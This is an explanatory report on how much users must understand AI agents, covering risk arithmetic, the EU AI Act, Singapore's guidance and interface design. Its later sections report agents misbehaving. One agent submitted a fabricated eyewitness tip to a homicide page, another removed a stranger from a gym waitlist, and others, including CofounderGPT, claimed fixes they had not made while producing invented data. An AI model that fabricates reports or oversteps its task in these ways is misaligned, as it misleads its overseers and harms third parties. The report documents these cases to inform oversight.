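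The minimum moves a long way when one number changes and the others stay as they were.

| Change from the starting case | Expected loss if the user catches nothing | Share the user must catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $50 | 60% |
| A backup cuts the loss to $500 | $5 | None |
| There are no safeguards | $100 | 80% |
| The agent can reach a larger account, so the loss is $50,000 | $500 | 96% |
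| The chance of harm is 6 per cent | $150 | 87% |

The same person may understand an agent well enough to let it sort her backed-up photographs, but not well enough to let it pay her bills. When a task requires a lot of understanding, she can lower that requirement without learning more about the agent, by keeping a backup or disconnecting her larger bank account.

Backups can restore files, but they can't take back information that has already been shared. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that shares the user's address with a restaurant while trying to book a table. When the booking fails and the agent tries another restaurant, the first one still has the address.

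People's stated preferences roughly follow this pattern. Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026) reports a survey by Okta, which sells identity-checking software. Only 37 per cent of North American consumers were ready to let AI make final decisions and act for them, or handle routine tasks and less important decisions. For most uses, more than half were willing if they could approve or undo the action. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 per cent of the software practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they were more likely to grant one if the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and 69.2 per cent said they were less likely to let it delete files.

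In practice, how much autonomy people give an agent may depend more on the person than on the task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers varied much more between developers than between activities. Fifty-three per cent gave high autonomy for testing, and 39 per cent still did so for security and compliance, where mistakes are likely to do more harm. Some developers may give more autonomy because they know their agents better, and others may just be bolder, but we can't tell which from the ratings. The developer's general level of autonomy and the activity together explained less than half of the variation.

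### Where the calculation goes wrong

The formula treats the size of the loss and the user's chance of catching it as independent, and they probably aren't. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to list 23 kinds of failure in delegated work. They then asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios and rate how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The kinds of failure that participants rated as more serious were generally the ones they rated as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 (−1 would mean that the rankings for seriousness and ease of noticing were exactly opposite). These ratings are perceptions, and some participants may have called a failure serious because it could go unnoticed.

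If the pattern is real, an average catch rate can be badly misleading. Suppose nine in ten harmful actions cost $500 and one in ten costs $45,500, so the average loss is still $5,000. A user who catches 80 per cent of the small ones and 20 per cent of the large ones catches 74 per cent overall, well above the formula's 60 per cent minimum. But her expected loss is about $37 on a job worth only $20.

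Safeguards also catch some of the same errors as the user's own checks. A spending cap will stop absurdly large payments, which she would have spotted anyway, but she must still find the mistaken payments that look plausible. Her attention also varies. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* cites research showing that the effectiveness of human approval changes with workload, interface design, familiarity and time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Salerno and colleagues, in their summary of the results, report that a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

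A user also doesn't know p, and a good record is weaker evidence than she might think. If an agent has done fifty similar jobs without harm, the true chance of harm could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With a chance that high, she would have to catch 87 per cent, as the table above shows. She would need around 150 clean jobs to be as confident that the chance was below 2 per cent, and an overnight update to the agent could make that record out of date.

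Checking also takes time, which the formula leaves out unless the value of that time has already been subtracted from B. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who had to supervise an agent so closely that the job took several times longer than doing it by hand. In the starting case, a user who spent $20 worth of time checking would gain nothing even if she caught every error.

The formula's most serious omission is harm to third parties, because L contains only the user's own losses. The Indian Express reported that an agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to move its user up. The formula would have counted a benefit and no loss. Even if L included other people's losses, the decision would not be the user's alone, because a customer who is wrongly sent a final demand bears part of the risk and gets none of the $20. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* asks whose consent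 should govern effects on bystanders who never dealt with the agent.

### Three views on when to start

Some people would require users to understand an agent before using it. Their best practical reason is that some mistakes can't be undone, so learning from them afterward is too late. Philosophers debating autonomous weapons have also developed a moral reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, examine the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of important decisions and therefore morally responsible for them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that involving a human doesn't guarantee that their involvement is effective, particularly when the system works faster than they can follow. If the bookkeeper approves payments she doesn't understand, she has little control over them,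 even though her employer can say a human is in charge.

A strict requirement that users understand an agent would keep many people from using one at all. Dougherty argues similarly about medicine that if no feasible reform could ensure that patients understand, insisting on understanding would rule out valuable treatment and research. It is also unclear how to give users the understanding a rule would demand. In the experiment by Rismani and colleagues, people who watched the longer explanation did better on a quiz but then made more mistakes in their letters.

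Others would design agents so that users need to understand very little. Washing machines succeeded this way, and in the calculation, a backup made the job worth handing over even if the user understood nothing about the agent. According to The Indian Express, Josh Miller, who runs The Browser Company, told WIRED that the most popular feature of its Dia browser is a personalised morning briefing, and that users don't need to know an agent produces it. Some products also have a second model review an agent's actions.

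Some evidence suggests that most agent activity is already fairly contained. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's public interface for developers. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A Claude model made these estimates without seeing the wider systems around the agents, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. The bookkeeper's job consists largely of payments and emails to customers, so the average is a poor guide to her case.

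Good design works best when the agent has a narrow job. If an agent that writes a morning briefing can only read and summarise, a mistake produces nothing worse than a bad page of text. But people want an agent for the Friday accounts because it can deal with whatever arrives in the mailbox, and removing every action that needs judgement would remove most of the reason to use it.

The remaining view is that users should start with close supervision and give the agent more autonomy as they come to understand it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing with three levels of autonomy. At "assist" the agent only proposes changes, at "approve" it makes them but needs confirmation for riskier ones, and at "autopilot" it acts without confirmation. At "approve", the default, the agent may edit files in the user's project freely but must ask before it writes elsewhere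 in the home directory, partly because it could otherwise change the settings that define its own permissions. The platform's developers have not yet moved any class of action to autopilot.

Users of Claude Code seem to follow a similar path without anyone planning it. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and this rose to more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

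That reading is plausible, but the figures would look the same if experienced users had grown tired of approval prompts, stopped refusing bad actions in advance, and so had to interrupt more often. People who dislike an agent also tend to quit before 750 sessions, so the experienced group leaves out many who had bad experiences.

Mittal and colleagues offer some support for learning through use. Participants who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as easier to notice than did those who found it plausible but had never experienced it. This may partly be because people can only report failures they noticed. Those who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious and were more willing to keep delegating. Experience may have made them more realistic, or complacent because nothing terrible had happened yet.

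For ordinary office work, growing autonomy seems the best of the three approaches, as long as it grows separately for each kind of action. After a hundred good reminders, a bookkeeper would be justified in letting the agent send reminders unsupervised, but would have learned almost nothing about how it handles payments. When an action could cause a large loss and can't be undone, users can't safely learn by trial, so the people who want understanding first are right unless a safeguard makes the loss small.

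### Knowing the task or knowing the technology

A minimum level of understanding is easier to reach if people already have the useful knowledge. A relevant Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code programming sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's apparent expertise at that task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more often than it corrected them.

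Job titles and programming skill did not determine the rating. In one of the study's examples, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert because she tells the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the unusual case it gets wrong at month-end. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

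Models also judged whether each session succeeded. A session counted as a "verified success" if the user achieved their goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing software tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices' sessions met this standard 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. With partial successes included, the figures were 77 per cent and 91 to 92 per cent. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the task seems to matter much more than mastery.

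The difference was also large in troubled sessions, for example those in which a test failed or the user became frustrated. Novices abandoned 19 per cent of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. A session counted as abandoned if it failed and the agent had written no code. Verified success in troubled sessions rose from 4 per cent for novices to 15 per cent for experts.

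Occupation mattered much less. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30 per cent of their sessions, and everyone else in about 26 per cent. Among sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupations was within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than that group.

This suggests that knowing the task helps more than knowing the technology. The bookkeeper's twenty years of experience then help her a good deal as a user. But to catch a wrong payment, she has to look at it and recognise that it is wrong. If she recognises 95 per cent of the wrong payments she sees but looks at only half of all payments, she catches about 48 per cent, which is below the 60 per cent in the starting case. Her knowledge of bookkeeping makes her good at recognising mistakes, but she needs to know the agent to decide which payments to look at.

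The study can't show how much each kind of knowledge contributes, because its expertise rating combines them. Someone who asks the agent to verify a particular result may know the subject, or may have learned that the agent tends to get such results wrong. Models also rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. A user whose agent keeps failing may look confused and therefore get a low expertise rating. A user who clearly states that the job is done may look more expert, and the statement also counts as evidence of success. Anthropic acknowledges that this kind of confirmation may have raised the managers' score.

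The data are also observational. Anthropic compared sessions with the same type of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupational group, which removes some obvious differences between users. But experts may still choose jobs that suit the agent better, and a lawyer who opens a programming tool is probably more technical than most lawyers. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people outside software believe they can use it. Outside researchers can't repeat the ratings because the transcripts are private. Still, the gap between novices and other users is large enough that some of it is probably real.

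Another problem with applying the results to the bookkeeper is that her agent's mistakes take longer to surface than errors in code. The study also did not measure harm, only success, so a session could count as a verified success even if the agent had done something its user would have refused, such as sending emails like the ones the students regretted.

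## What laws and published guidance require users to know

The European Union's AI Act is the main law on what people should know about the AI they use. It entered into force in August 2024, and its parts apply from different dates. In July 2026 an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened the Act's duty to train staff and postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Singapore has published guidance specifically on agents, and in 2023 OpenAI proposed practices for governing them.

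### Who has duties under the AI Act

The Act places duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows that the definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If the firm of kitchen fitters is in the EU, it is a deployer and the bookkeeper is on its staff. The Act may also cover a firm outside the EU if people in the EU use what its agent produces.

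Four articles deal with what people know about a system and whether they can oversee it.

| Article | Who has the duty | Towards whom | Which systems | From when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4: AI literacy | Providers and deployers | Staff and others who use AI on their behalf | All AI systems | 2 February 2025; new wording from 27 July 2026 |
| 13: instructions for use | Providers | Deployers | High-risk | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
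| 14: human oversight | Providers | Deployers and the people who oversee the system for them | High-risk | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26: use and oversight | Deployers | The people they assign to oversight, and those the system affects | High-risk | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The 2027 date applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices. The rules were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively, but were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it has since updated, the first of these standards came out only in October 2026.

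Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that a high-risk system in use before the relevant date generally falls under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Developers change agents often, so whether the rules cover an older high-risk agent will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

### Article 4 and the training of staff

Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". They must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. They must still take account of users' knowledge and experience, the setting in which the AI will be used, and the people it will affect.

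The old wording set a level that an employer could fail to reach. The European Commission, the EU's executive, still held that employers did not have to measure what their employees knew, according to Commission answers published by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reported that national authorities would start supervising the duty on 3 August 2026. The new wording took effect a week earlier, so the stricter old wording applied for almost eighteen months without their supervision.

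The duty covers ordinary chatbots as well as agents, and applies to organisations of any size. It extends to contractors, so the kitchen firm would owe it to a freelance bookkeeper too. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the Act does not require a standard course or certificate, but advises organisations to record what training they gave, what it covered, how long it lasted and who took part.

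The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. This is much broader than being able to predict what one agent will do. The German regulator suggests three stages of training, the first covering the terms and history of AI and an overview of the technology. The bookkeeper could complete that stage and still not know whether her agent asks before it pays a bill. She would be more likely to find out in the later stages, which cover the AI her organisation uses and her own role. The regulator also recommends refresher training when systems change, which makes sense for an agent that may behave differently after an overnight update.

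### Whether an agent counts as high-risk

The other three articles matter to the bookkeeper only if her agent is a high-risk system. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act covers agents under its general definition of an AI system, not as a separate category. The high-risk rules apply only to agents that meet the same criteria as any other system.

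Under Annex III, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal summary, lists Annex III's areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Paying suppliers and sending reminders aren't on the list, so an agent sold only for that work would not normally be high-risk.

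The law is less clear about an agent sold for almost any use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that presents its system as broadly useful must consistently exclude high-risk uses. Otherwise the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, and the system would count as high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted it, for example by showing the agent ranking job applicants.

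On this reading, some general-purpose consumer agents would fall under the high-risk articles, even if most of their customers only want help with email. But the guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers can also avoid the classification by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all their materials, and many probably will.

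A customer who ignores such an exclusion may take on the provider's duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that this can happen to an organisation that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. If the owner of the kitchen firm asked the bookkeeper to have the agent sift forty applications for a fitter's job, the firm might have to assess the system's risks, write technical documentation and register it in an EU database. A small firm could hardly do all this. Having the owner make the final choice would not by itself take the system out of the high-risk category. Splitting the work among several agents wouldn't reliably help either, because the draft guidelines treat linked systems that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system.

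The bookkeeper could foresee this only if she knew that the law treats sorting applicants differently from paying bills. She is unlikely to learn that from the agent's behaviour, since the agent may do both jobs equally readily.

### Instructions and oversight for high-risk systems

Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must supply instructions for use that deployers can understand. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, capabilities and limitations, the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, the measures for human oversight, and any changes to the system that the provider has already planned. Good instructions for an agent could cover much of what a user needs to predict, including typical failures. But the provider's duty is to inform the deployer, so a firm could receive good instructions that the bookkeeper using the agent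 never reads.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design and supply a high-risk system so that these people are able to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
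- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it safely to a halt.

This covers two of the user's four jobs, watching and correcting, in some detail, but barely covers instructing the system. That may be because the wording suits a system that produces a score or recommendation for a person to act on. A person can ignore a faulty credit score, but ignoring an email that an agent has already sent doesn't undo it. The duty to make intervention possible would therefore matter most before an agent acts.

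Article 14 requires providers to ensure that overseers are "enabled" to understand the system, to the extent that this is appropriate and proportionate, but providers need not show that any particular overseer does understand it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard it would be to enforce the requirement on awareness of automation bias. It also argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause that bias. For example, an overseer who knows that people over-rely on machines may still approve a bad payment at the end of a long day.

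The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Deployers must also use the system according to its instructions, monitor it, and generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

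Competence and training appear as separate requirements, so a course does not seem to be enough if the person still can't oversee the system. Cabral (2025), writing before the Omnibus, argued that an overseer needs specialised knowledge of the particular system, while staff covered only by Article 4 need more general knowledge. By that standard, the engineer who knows how language models work but not how her new employer's agent behaves would not yet be qualified to oversee it.

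### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whatever the level of risk. Under the last of its four parts, organisations should enable end users to take responsibility. According to a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, organisations should at least tell users what range of actions the agent can take, what data it can access and what the users are responsible for. A user who knows the agent's range of actions can foresee what kinds of action it might take, which is about as much as the argument from authorisation required.

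IMDA, the Singaporean agency that developed the framework, deals separately with people who interact with an agent and people who integrate one into their work. Conventus Law's summary for businesses gives customer service and HR agents as examples for the first group. People in this group may not have chosen the agent and usually can't supervise it, but they can use information and a way to reach someone who can help. Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, reports that the framework calls for organisations to disclose that an agent is involved and to provide points at which a human takes over.

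Organisations should train staff who work with an agent, such as programmers with coding assistants or the bookkeeper, to use and oversee it, in addition to giving them the baseline information. The training should also help them keep the basic skills of their trade. The framework warns that agents may take over the entry-level tasks on which people learn those skills. A new bookkeeper who had never paid bills by hand might not recognise a duplicate bill when the agent paid it.

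The distinction is useful because it matches what people are told to what they have to do. It is less helpful for people who use an agent privately, because they have to instruct and supervise it as an employee would, but have no employer to train them.

### OpenAI's proposal from 2023

OpenAI published the white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* in December 2023, before agents were common consumer products. The paper divides responsibility among the model's developer, the system's deployer and the user. It says the deployer or user should assess whether an agent suits a task before relying on it, and suggests requiring the user's approval for some actions. It also says users should be able to see what the agent is doing and shut it down.

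The paper noted that deployers must somehow ensure that users have enough context to understand what they are approving, a difficulty that later guidance has not removed. OpenAI offered these non-binding practices as a starting point for discussion and left many questions open.

### Whether anyone must prove that the user understood

None of these texts requires users to pass a test or organisations to prove that their users understand the system. Article 4 requires measures, Article 13 requires information, and Article 14 requires a system that people are able to understand. Singapore's guidance recommends information and training. Article 26 comes closest to requiring understanding, because an employer whose overseer is incompetent has broken the rule even if the overseer attended training. But it doesn't specify how to establish competence, and attendance records would be weak evidence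 of it.

There are practical reasons for leaving this open. The German regulator argues that no single format could suit all organisations, systems and tasks, and a compulsory test would burden small firms. A poor test could also give false reassurance, as the quiz in the experiment by Rismani and colleagues would have done. That is a reason to test the right thing, such as whether people can predict or catch mistakes. Other fields do require practical tests, such as the driving test.

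Article 4 is probably the only one of the four articles that applies to the bookkeeper's usual Friday work. Her firm could probably meet the requirement by spending an hour showing her how the agent handles bills and noting the date and topics covered. The note would not show whether she knows that the agent might pay the same bill twice. The German regulator warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm, so the firm has a financial reason to check whether the training worked as well as a legal reason to keep the note.

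Under Singapore's baseline, she would also learn that the agent can make payments and read the whole mailbox, and that she is responsible for checking its work. She might still not know how it fills in details that her instruction leaves out, unless the training covered that too.

If she uses the same agent at home to plan a holiday, Article 4 does not require anyone to train her, because she is not using it on anyone's behalf. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* describes a separate duty on providers, in force since 2 August 2026, to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious, as it would be to her.

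## How explanation and practice build understanding

Knowing that her agent is an AI system does not help the bookkeeper predict whether it will pay a bill twice. She can learn part of what she needs to know from each of three sources: what someone tells her before she first uses the agent, what the screen shows while it works, and what she gets afterwards.

| What she needs to know | Before first use | While it works | Afterwards |
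| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it can do, and how well | Jobs the developer tested, with error rates | Little | Results she can check against the bank |
| What it can access | The full list | Only what it is using | Only what it used |
| Typical failures | Known ones | Stalls and repeated attempts | Mistakes, if she looks for them |
| What it assumes | Standing defaults | Guesses in this job, in time to correct them | Guesses in this job, perhaps too late |
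| Her own part | What to check, how to stop it | Requests to sign in or decide | What is still unfinished |

A user has to learn beforehand what an agent can access. If the agent has never opened the firm's letters to its lawyer, no progress display or report will show that it could. A developer can list the agent's default assumptions in advance but not the guess it will make about an unusual credit note, so the best time for the user to learn about that guess is while the agent is working.

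### A notice for the bookkeeper

Half a page could cover most of the first column. The product and details in this example are invented.

> This agent can read your calendar and every message in the firm's mailbox, including the archive. It can send and delete email in your name, and pay up to £1,000 at a time from the firm's payment account. Unless you tell it otherwise, it treats "due" as due today or overdue. It pays known suppliers and sends first reminders without asking, but cannot pay a new account number until you approve. It usually asks before it sends a final demand, but not always. It sometimes pays a bill twice when the supplier sends it again under a new number. In a long job it can lose an instruction you gave early on, and it sometimes reports work as finished when it isn't. It has no record of what you agreed by phone unless you write it down. You should compare its payments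 with the bank's list every Friday. The Stop button at the top of the screen stops the agent, but will not bring back emails or payments that have already gone. If a payment is wrong, you should ring the bank at once. This notice describes the version of 1 October, and we will send a new one if anything here changes.

The harness enforces the £1,000 limit in the notice, so the limit holds whatever the model produces. The model only tends to ask before a final demand, so the developer should write that it "usually" asks or, better, give a figure for how often it does. If the notice stated both with the same confidence, she would rely on the tendency as if it were a limit.

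She may also forget the notice within a week. *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which students formed their ideas of web search engines more from the engines' cues and feedback than from instruction. So the facts in the notice should also appear where they matter. For example, the payment limit could appear beside each payment.

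### Two pictures for lay people

A notice covers one product, but a general picture of agents might help users with surprises that the notice leaves out. In a May 2026 article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, two cognitive psychologists suggest thinking of agents as "button-pushing explorers". One of their college students believed that someone at OpenAI or Anthropic reads and approves every response.

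The picture of agents as explorers comes from neural networks that learned to play Atari video games. A network took an action, observed what changed, and adjusted so that actions that had earned points became more likely. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must do many things right before earning any points, so the early networks made no progress. Researchers then rewarded networks for reaching new places as well, and they began to get through the game's pyramid in a way that looked like planning. The psychologists argue that today's agents are still fundamentally explorers of this kind, and that people who see them this way will ask what shaped an agent's behaviour and what the agent might be missing.

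Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, offers a more exact account, which he calls a minimal working model. It makes four distinctions. The first is between the task a model was trained on, predicting the next piece of text, and the product built around the model, which may use tools. The second is between the range of outputs a model could produce and the one it produces this time. The third is among three kinds of memory: what training left in the model, what is in the context, and what the product stores elsewhere. The fourth is between competence at a task and agency, in the sense of having beliefs and intentions.

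Neither article reports a test of whether readers get better at predicting what an agent will do, so the comparison below is a judgement about which mistakes each account should prevent.

| Wrong prediction | Button-pushing explorer | Lin's distinctions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It only produces text, so it can't do much harm | Should prevent it | Should prevent it |
| It will stop where a sensible person would | Should prevent it | May help a little |
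| It handled this bill correctly, so it always will | May help a little | Should prevent it |
| I corrected it last week, so it has learned | May encourage it | Should prevent it |
| It apologised, so it will take more care | Should prevent it | Should prevent it |

The explorer picture is wrong about learning. The Atari networks themselves changed as they adjusted, but Lin explains that a model in a finished product normally stays fixed while people use it, so the bookkeeper's correction doesn't change the model. Lin advises asking where a particular product keeps information and how it reuses that information.

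The psychologists also say that people can often work out a new environment from a few observations, while agents have to try many actions. But they acknowledge that today's agents can write and run code and carry out projects with many steps, which someone relying on this picture alone would hardly expect. The picture is therefore a poor guide to how capable agents are, though it may still help users predict where agents will fail to stop.

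PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* describes a routine test in which Anthropic instructed its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. One page, about an unsolved homicide, had a form for tips. The model made up an eyewitness account and submitted it, since the instructions didn't rule out submitting a form. The tip ended up as spam and never reached detectives.

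Someone who pictured the agent as an explorer might have foreseen the click, because the form had a button and the rules left it available. Lin's distinctions are less useful for predicting the click than for interpreting it afterwards, when they give readers a reason not to conclude that the model wanted to mislead the police. The explorer picture is probably the better one for the bookkeeper to start with, provided someone adds that the agent won't necessarily remember what went wrong last time. Either is likely to help her only modestly, given how little the longer explanation helped people in the experiment by Rismani and colleagues.

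### Showing more of the work

Degachi and colleagues tested whether people learn how a system works when its interface shows more information. They used conversational search, in which a model searches the web and answers in a chat. Sixteen people each did four tasks, such as identifying a mushroom, each with a different version of the interface. The first version gave only the answer. The second added links to sources, the third also showed the search query the system had written, and the fourth added a line on whether the sources contained the answer.

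The researchers meant the links to show that the system searched online, and the query to show that it drew on the earlier conversation. People liked the links and often clicked on them. Only three participants, who already knew more than most about such systems, connected the links with online search, though in two cases the query and links together suggested it. Participants found the query useful for repeating the search in an ordinary search engine, but didn't use it to work out the role of the conversation. The links and query therefore helped people check answers more than understand the system.

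Average satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 5.00 with the plainest version, then 4.60, 3.38 and 4.33 with the next three. Individual ratings varied widely. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so tiredness or a run of bad answers could explain some of the decline. Lower satisfaction may also be a good thing if people have noticed real faults. The participants came from the researchers' network and rated their own technical knowledge highly, so the bookkeeper might benefit even less from such additions.

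Unlike search systems, which only answer questions, computer use agents click and type in other software. In the first phase of *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (2026), Apple researchers Cheng, Liang and colleagues reviewed nine of these agents and interviewed eight practitioners in design and AI. They sorted the design questions into four areas: the user's request, the explanation of what the agent does, the user's control over it, and the user's mental model of the agent.

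In the second phase, 20 people gave tasks to a browser agent that was really a researcher working behind the scenes. An overlapping paper, *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) by Liang, Barik and colleagues, describes the sessions. Participants booked holiday rentals or shopped online for 90 minutes, and the tasks included ambiguous requests, errors and high risks. The researchers coded 612 of the participants' remarks, and all fitted the existing categories. This suggests the list covers what users raise, at least for shopping and travel, but it does not show which displays help them predict what an agent will do.

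heise online's *Apple Study* reported that people prefer weaker but transparent agents to powerful ones they can't see into. Sessions with a single simulated agent are a weak test of such a trade-off, because people who ask for more information don't have to give up any performance to get it. They may also want to see more in a first session than they would read after fifty Fridays.

Liang and colleagues distinguish between a user who watches the agent and one who leaves it running in the background. A bookkeeper at her desk can catch a wrong assumption in a preview of the next payment or in a plan she can edit. If she has gone to lunch, the preview is useless, and she needs a message on her phone that the agent has stopped and is waiting for her.

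### Why a full log can hide a mistake

Giving the user a complete record after the work is done may not help her find mistakes. Suppose the Friday job took 300 tool calls. Reading the log at ten seconds per call would take the bookkeeper fifty minutes, and she could easily miss the duplicate payment, which would look like the first successful payment and appear perhaps 140 lines further down. The log lists payments in order of time, but she needs them grouped by supplier to spot the duplicate.

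A log is even less helpful with things the agent didn't do. It doesn't show the question the agent failed to ask about the word "due", or the phone call it had no information about. The novices who were shown long streams of progress reports had trouble with much shorter jobs than hers.

She still needs the full record in case money goes missing, and Liang and colleagues include whether users can review past actions among the main design questions. On an ordinary Friday, a one-page report would serve her better. It could list payments by supplier, with possible duplicates at the top, followed by emails to customers, unfinished work and the points where the agent filled a gap in her instruction. The payments and emails can come straight from the bank and the mail system, but much of the list of gaps can come only from the model, so that part is harder to trust.

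### Letting the agent teach its user

Notices and logs are the same for every user, but users misunderstand different things. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that the model itself should identify and correct each person's misunderstandings. Most interpretability research, which studies why AI models behave as they do, inspects a model from outside or examines its internal workings. In agentic interpretability, the model would take the initiative in a multi-turn conversation, tracking what the user knows and where she is confused. She would use its explanations to understand the model better.

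Kim and colleagues compare this to a good teacher. A model that knew nothing about its user would have to guess what she needed or explain everything, and she would have to keep reminding it what she didn't know. The same idea might apply to the bookkeeper. She writes, "Check the inbox for bills, the archive is private." The agent has access to both, and her wording suggests she thinks it can't open the archive. It tells her that it can and asks whether she wants to remove that access.

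An explanation that adapts to the user's replies would address assumptions that neither side thinks to mention, which a notice can't do. But Kim and colleagues' paper is a proposal with hypothetical examples, and it mainly aims to teach people concepts that models have and humans don't, rather than to prepare office workers for a routine task. Kim and colleagues also admit that the method would be hard to evaluate, since each user's replies change the explanation. The agent would also have to maintain a model of its user, which could alter its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

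The more basic difficulty is that the model's explanations of itself may be wrong. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach depends on a cooperative model and could miss important behaviour in a deceptive one. They think methods that examine the model's internals may suit high-stakes uses better. They also suggest combining the two approaches, which a developer could do but the bookkeeper couldn't. Researchers would question a model while altering parts of it, and compare its explanations with the effects.

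### When an agent's account is false

A model can give a false account of its actions without being deceptive. When the bookkeeper asks why the agent paid a bill twice, the model runs again on the text in its context and produces an explanation. The context may contain a record of both payments, but it doesn't contain the computation that led to them. The explanation can therefore be fluent and plausible without being faithful, that is, without giving the factors that actually produced the action. Some participants in the search study had encountered a simple version of this problem in tools that made up links or looked for sources only after writing the answer.

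*‘Caught Red-Handed’*, a Common Dreams news report, covers a British study that collected nearly 700 incidents of apparent "scheming" by AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. Users had reported the incidents on the social network X. Some described agents that claimed to have finished tasks they couldn't do, or to have fixed code they hadn't. One agent, CofounderGPT, repeatedly said it had fixed a dashboard fault, and it produced invented data that made this look true. When its user confronted it, it wrote, "I was rushing to fix the feed so you'd stop being angry."

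The user could disprove the first claim by looking at the dashboard, but he had no similar way to check the second, which was about the agent's motive. The second claim may be more convincing because it sounds like a confession, but it came from the same system as the false report. Someone who accepted it might conclude that staying calm would prevent the agent from making something up again, and there is little reason to expect that.

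We can't tell from these incidents how often agents give false accounts, because people post striking failures and rarely post accurate reports. A rise in such posts could also partly reflect more people using agents. Calling the behaviour "scheming" assumes an intention that a screenshot can't establish. For the bookkeeper, though, the practical problem is the same whether the agent deceived her or made a mistake. She should get the facts about payments from the bank, and treat the agent's reasons as guesses until its later behaviour supports them.

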